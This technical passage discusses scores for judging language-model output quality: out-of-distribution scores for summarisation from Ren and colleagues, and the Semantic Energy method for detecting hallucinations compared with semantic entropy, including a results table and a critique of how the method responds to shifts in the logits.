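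Ren and colleagues had three people rate each summary from 1 to 5, for 100 documents from each of four collections. The ratings, divided by 5, averaged 0.70 on XSum and 0.62 on CNN/DailyMail, but 0.45 on Reddit stories and 0.38 on chat transcripts. A system that refused every unfamiliar document would therefore discard many good summaries of CNN articles.

They also measured how well each score ranked summaries by quality, using Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On familiar articles, perplexity had a τ of 0.256 and the relative Mahalanobis score had 0.053. When they pooled all four collections, relative Mahalanobis did better, with 0.385 compared with 0.300 for perplexity. Converting the two scores to percentiles and adding them gave 0.415.

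These results match those for image classifiers, where a softmax score detects wrong answers on familiar inputs and a feature-based score detects unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues did not report τ for energy, so how well energy predicts the quality of a summary remains unknown.

### Semantic Energy and repeated false answers

Newer work uses logits to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. The usual baseline is semantic entropy. A system asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. If three of five equally likely answers are "Paris" and two are "Lyon", the semantic entropy is 0.67, and if all five agree, it is 0.

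A model can repeat the same mistake, so agreement among its answers does not make them true. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested two language models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, on factual questions in Chinese (CSQA) and English (TriviaQA). When all of Qwen3-8B's answers to a CSQA question had the same meaning, 44% of those answers were wrong.

Their score uses the logits of the tokens that the model actually generated. For a group of answers C out of n samples, it is

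U(C) = −(1/n) Σ_{x in C} (average logit of the tokens in x)

A lower value means the answer is more reliable. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones. The last two columns cover only questions for which all the answers had the same meaning.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic entropy, one meaning | Semantic Energy, one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
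| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 71.6% | 76.1% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6% | 74.8% | 50.0% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 77.4% | 80.2% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 75.1% | 81.0% | 50.0% | 65.8% |

Semantic Energy had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on every dataset, by 3 to 6 points overall. It is still a weak filter, because a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers also accepts 64% to 75% of the wrong ones. When all the answers to a question agree, semantic entropy is always 0 and its AUROC is 50%, so any informative score would do better.

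Despite its name, Semantic Energy is not the log-sum-exp score. For a generated token x_t, the softmax formula gives

−f_t(x_t) = −log p_t(x_t) − S_t

The first term on the right is the token's contribution to perplexity, and the second is its free energy. Semantic Energy adds the two. Ma and colleagues' main comparisons use only semantic entropy as a baseline, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from each term. If the average log-probability of the answers did equally well, a developer would not need the raw logits and could use an ordinary interface that returns log-probabilities.

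The ranking of answers by this score also depends on the overall level of the logits, because the score divides by the number of samples rather than the size of the group. Suppose all five answers to one question agree, with an average logit of 10, while three of five answers to another question agree, with an average logit of 18. The scores are −10 and −10.8, so the second answer looks more reliable. If we add 10 to every logit, the model generates the same text with the same probabilities, but the scores become −20 and −16.8 and the order reverses. The same change lowers every ordinary energy score by 10, so their order stays the same.

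Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only because of the network's initialisation and the regularisation used in training, since cross-entropy is "invariant to the scale of the logits". Strictly, cross-entropy is invariant to adding the same constant to every logit, but not to scaling them, because multiplying them all by 2 changes the probabilities. The paper's explanation otherwise agrees with the earlier analysis of the mean logit.
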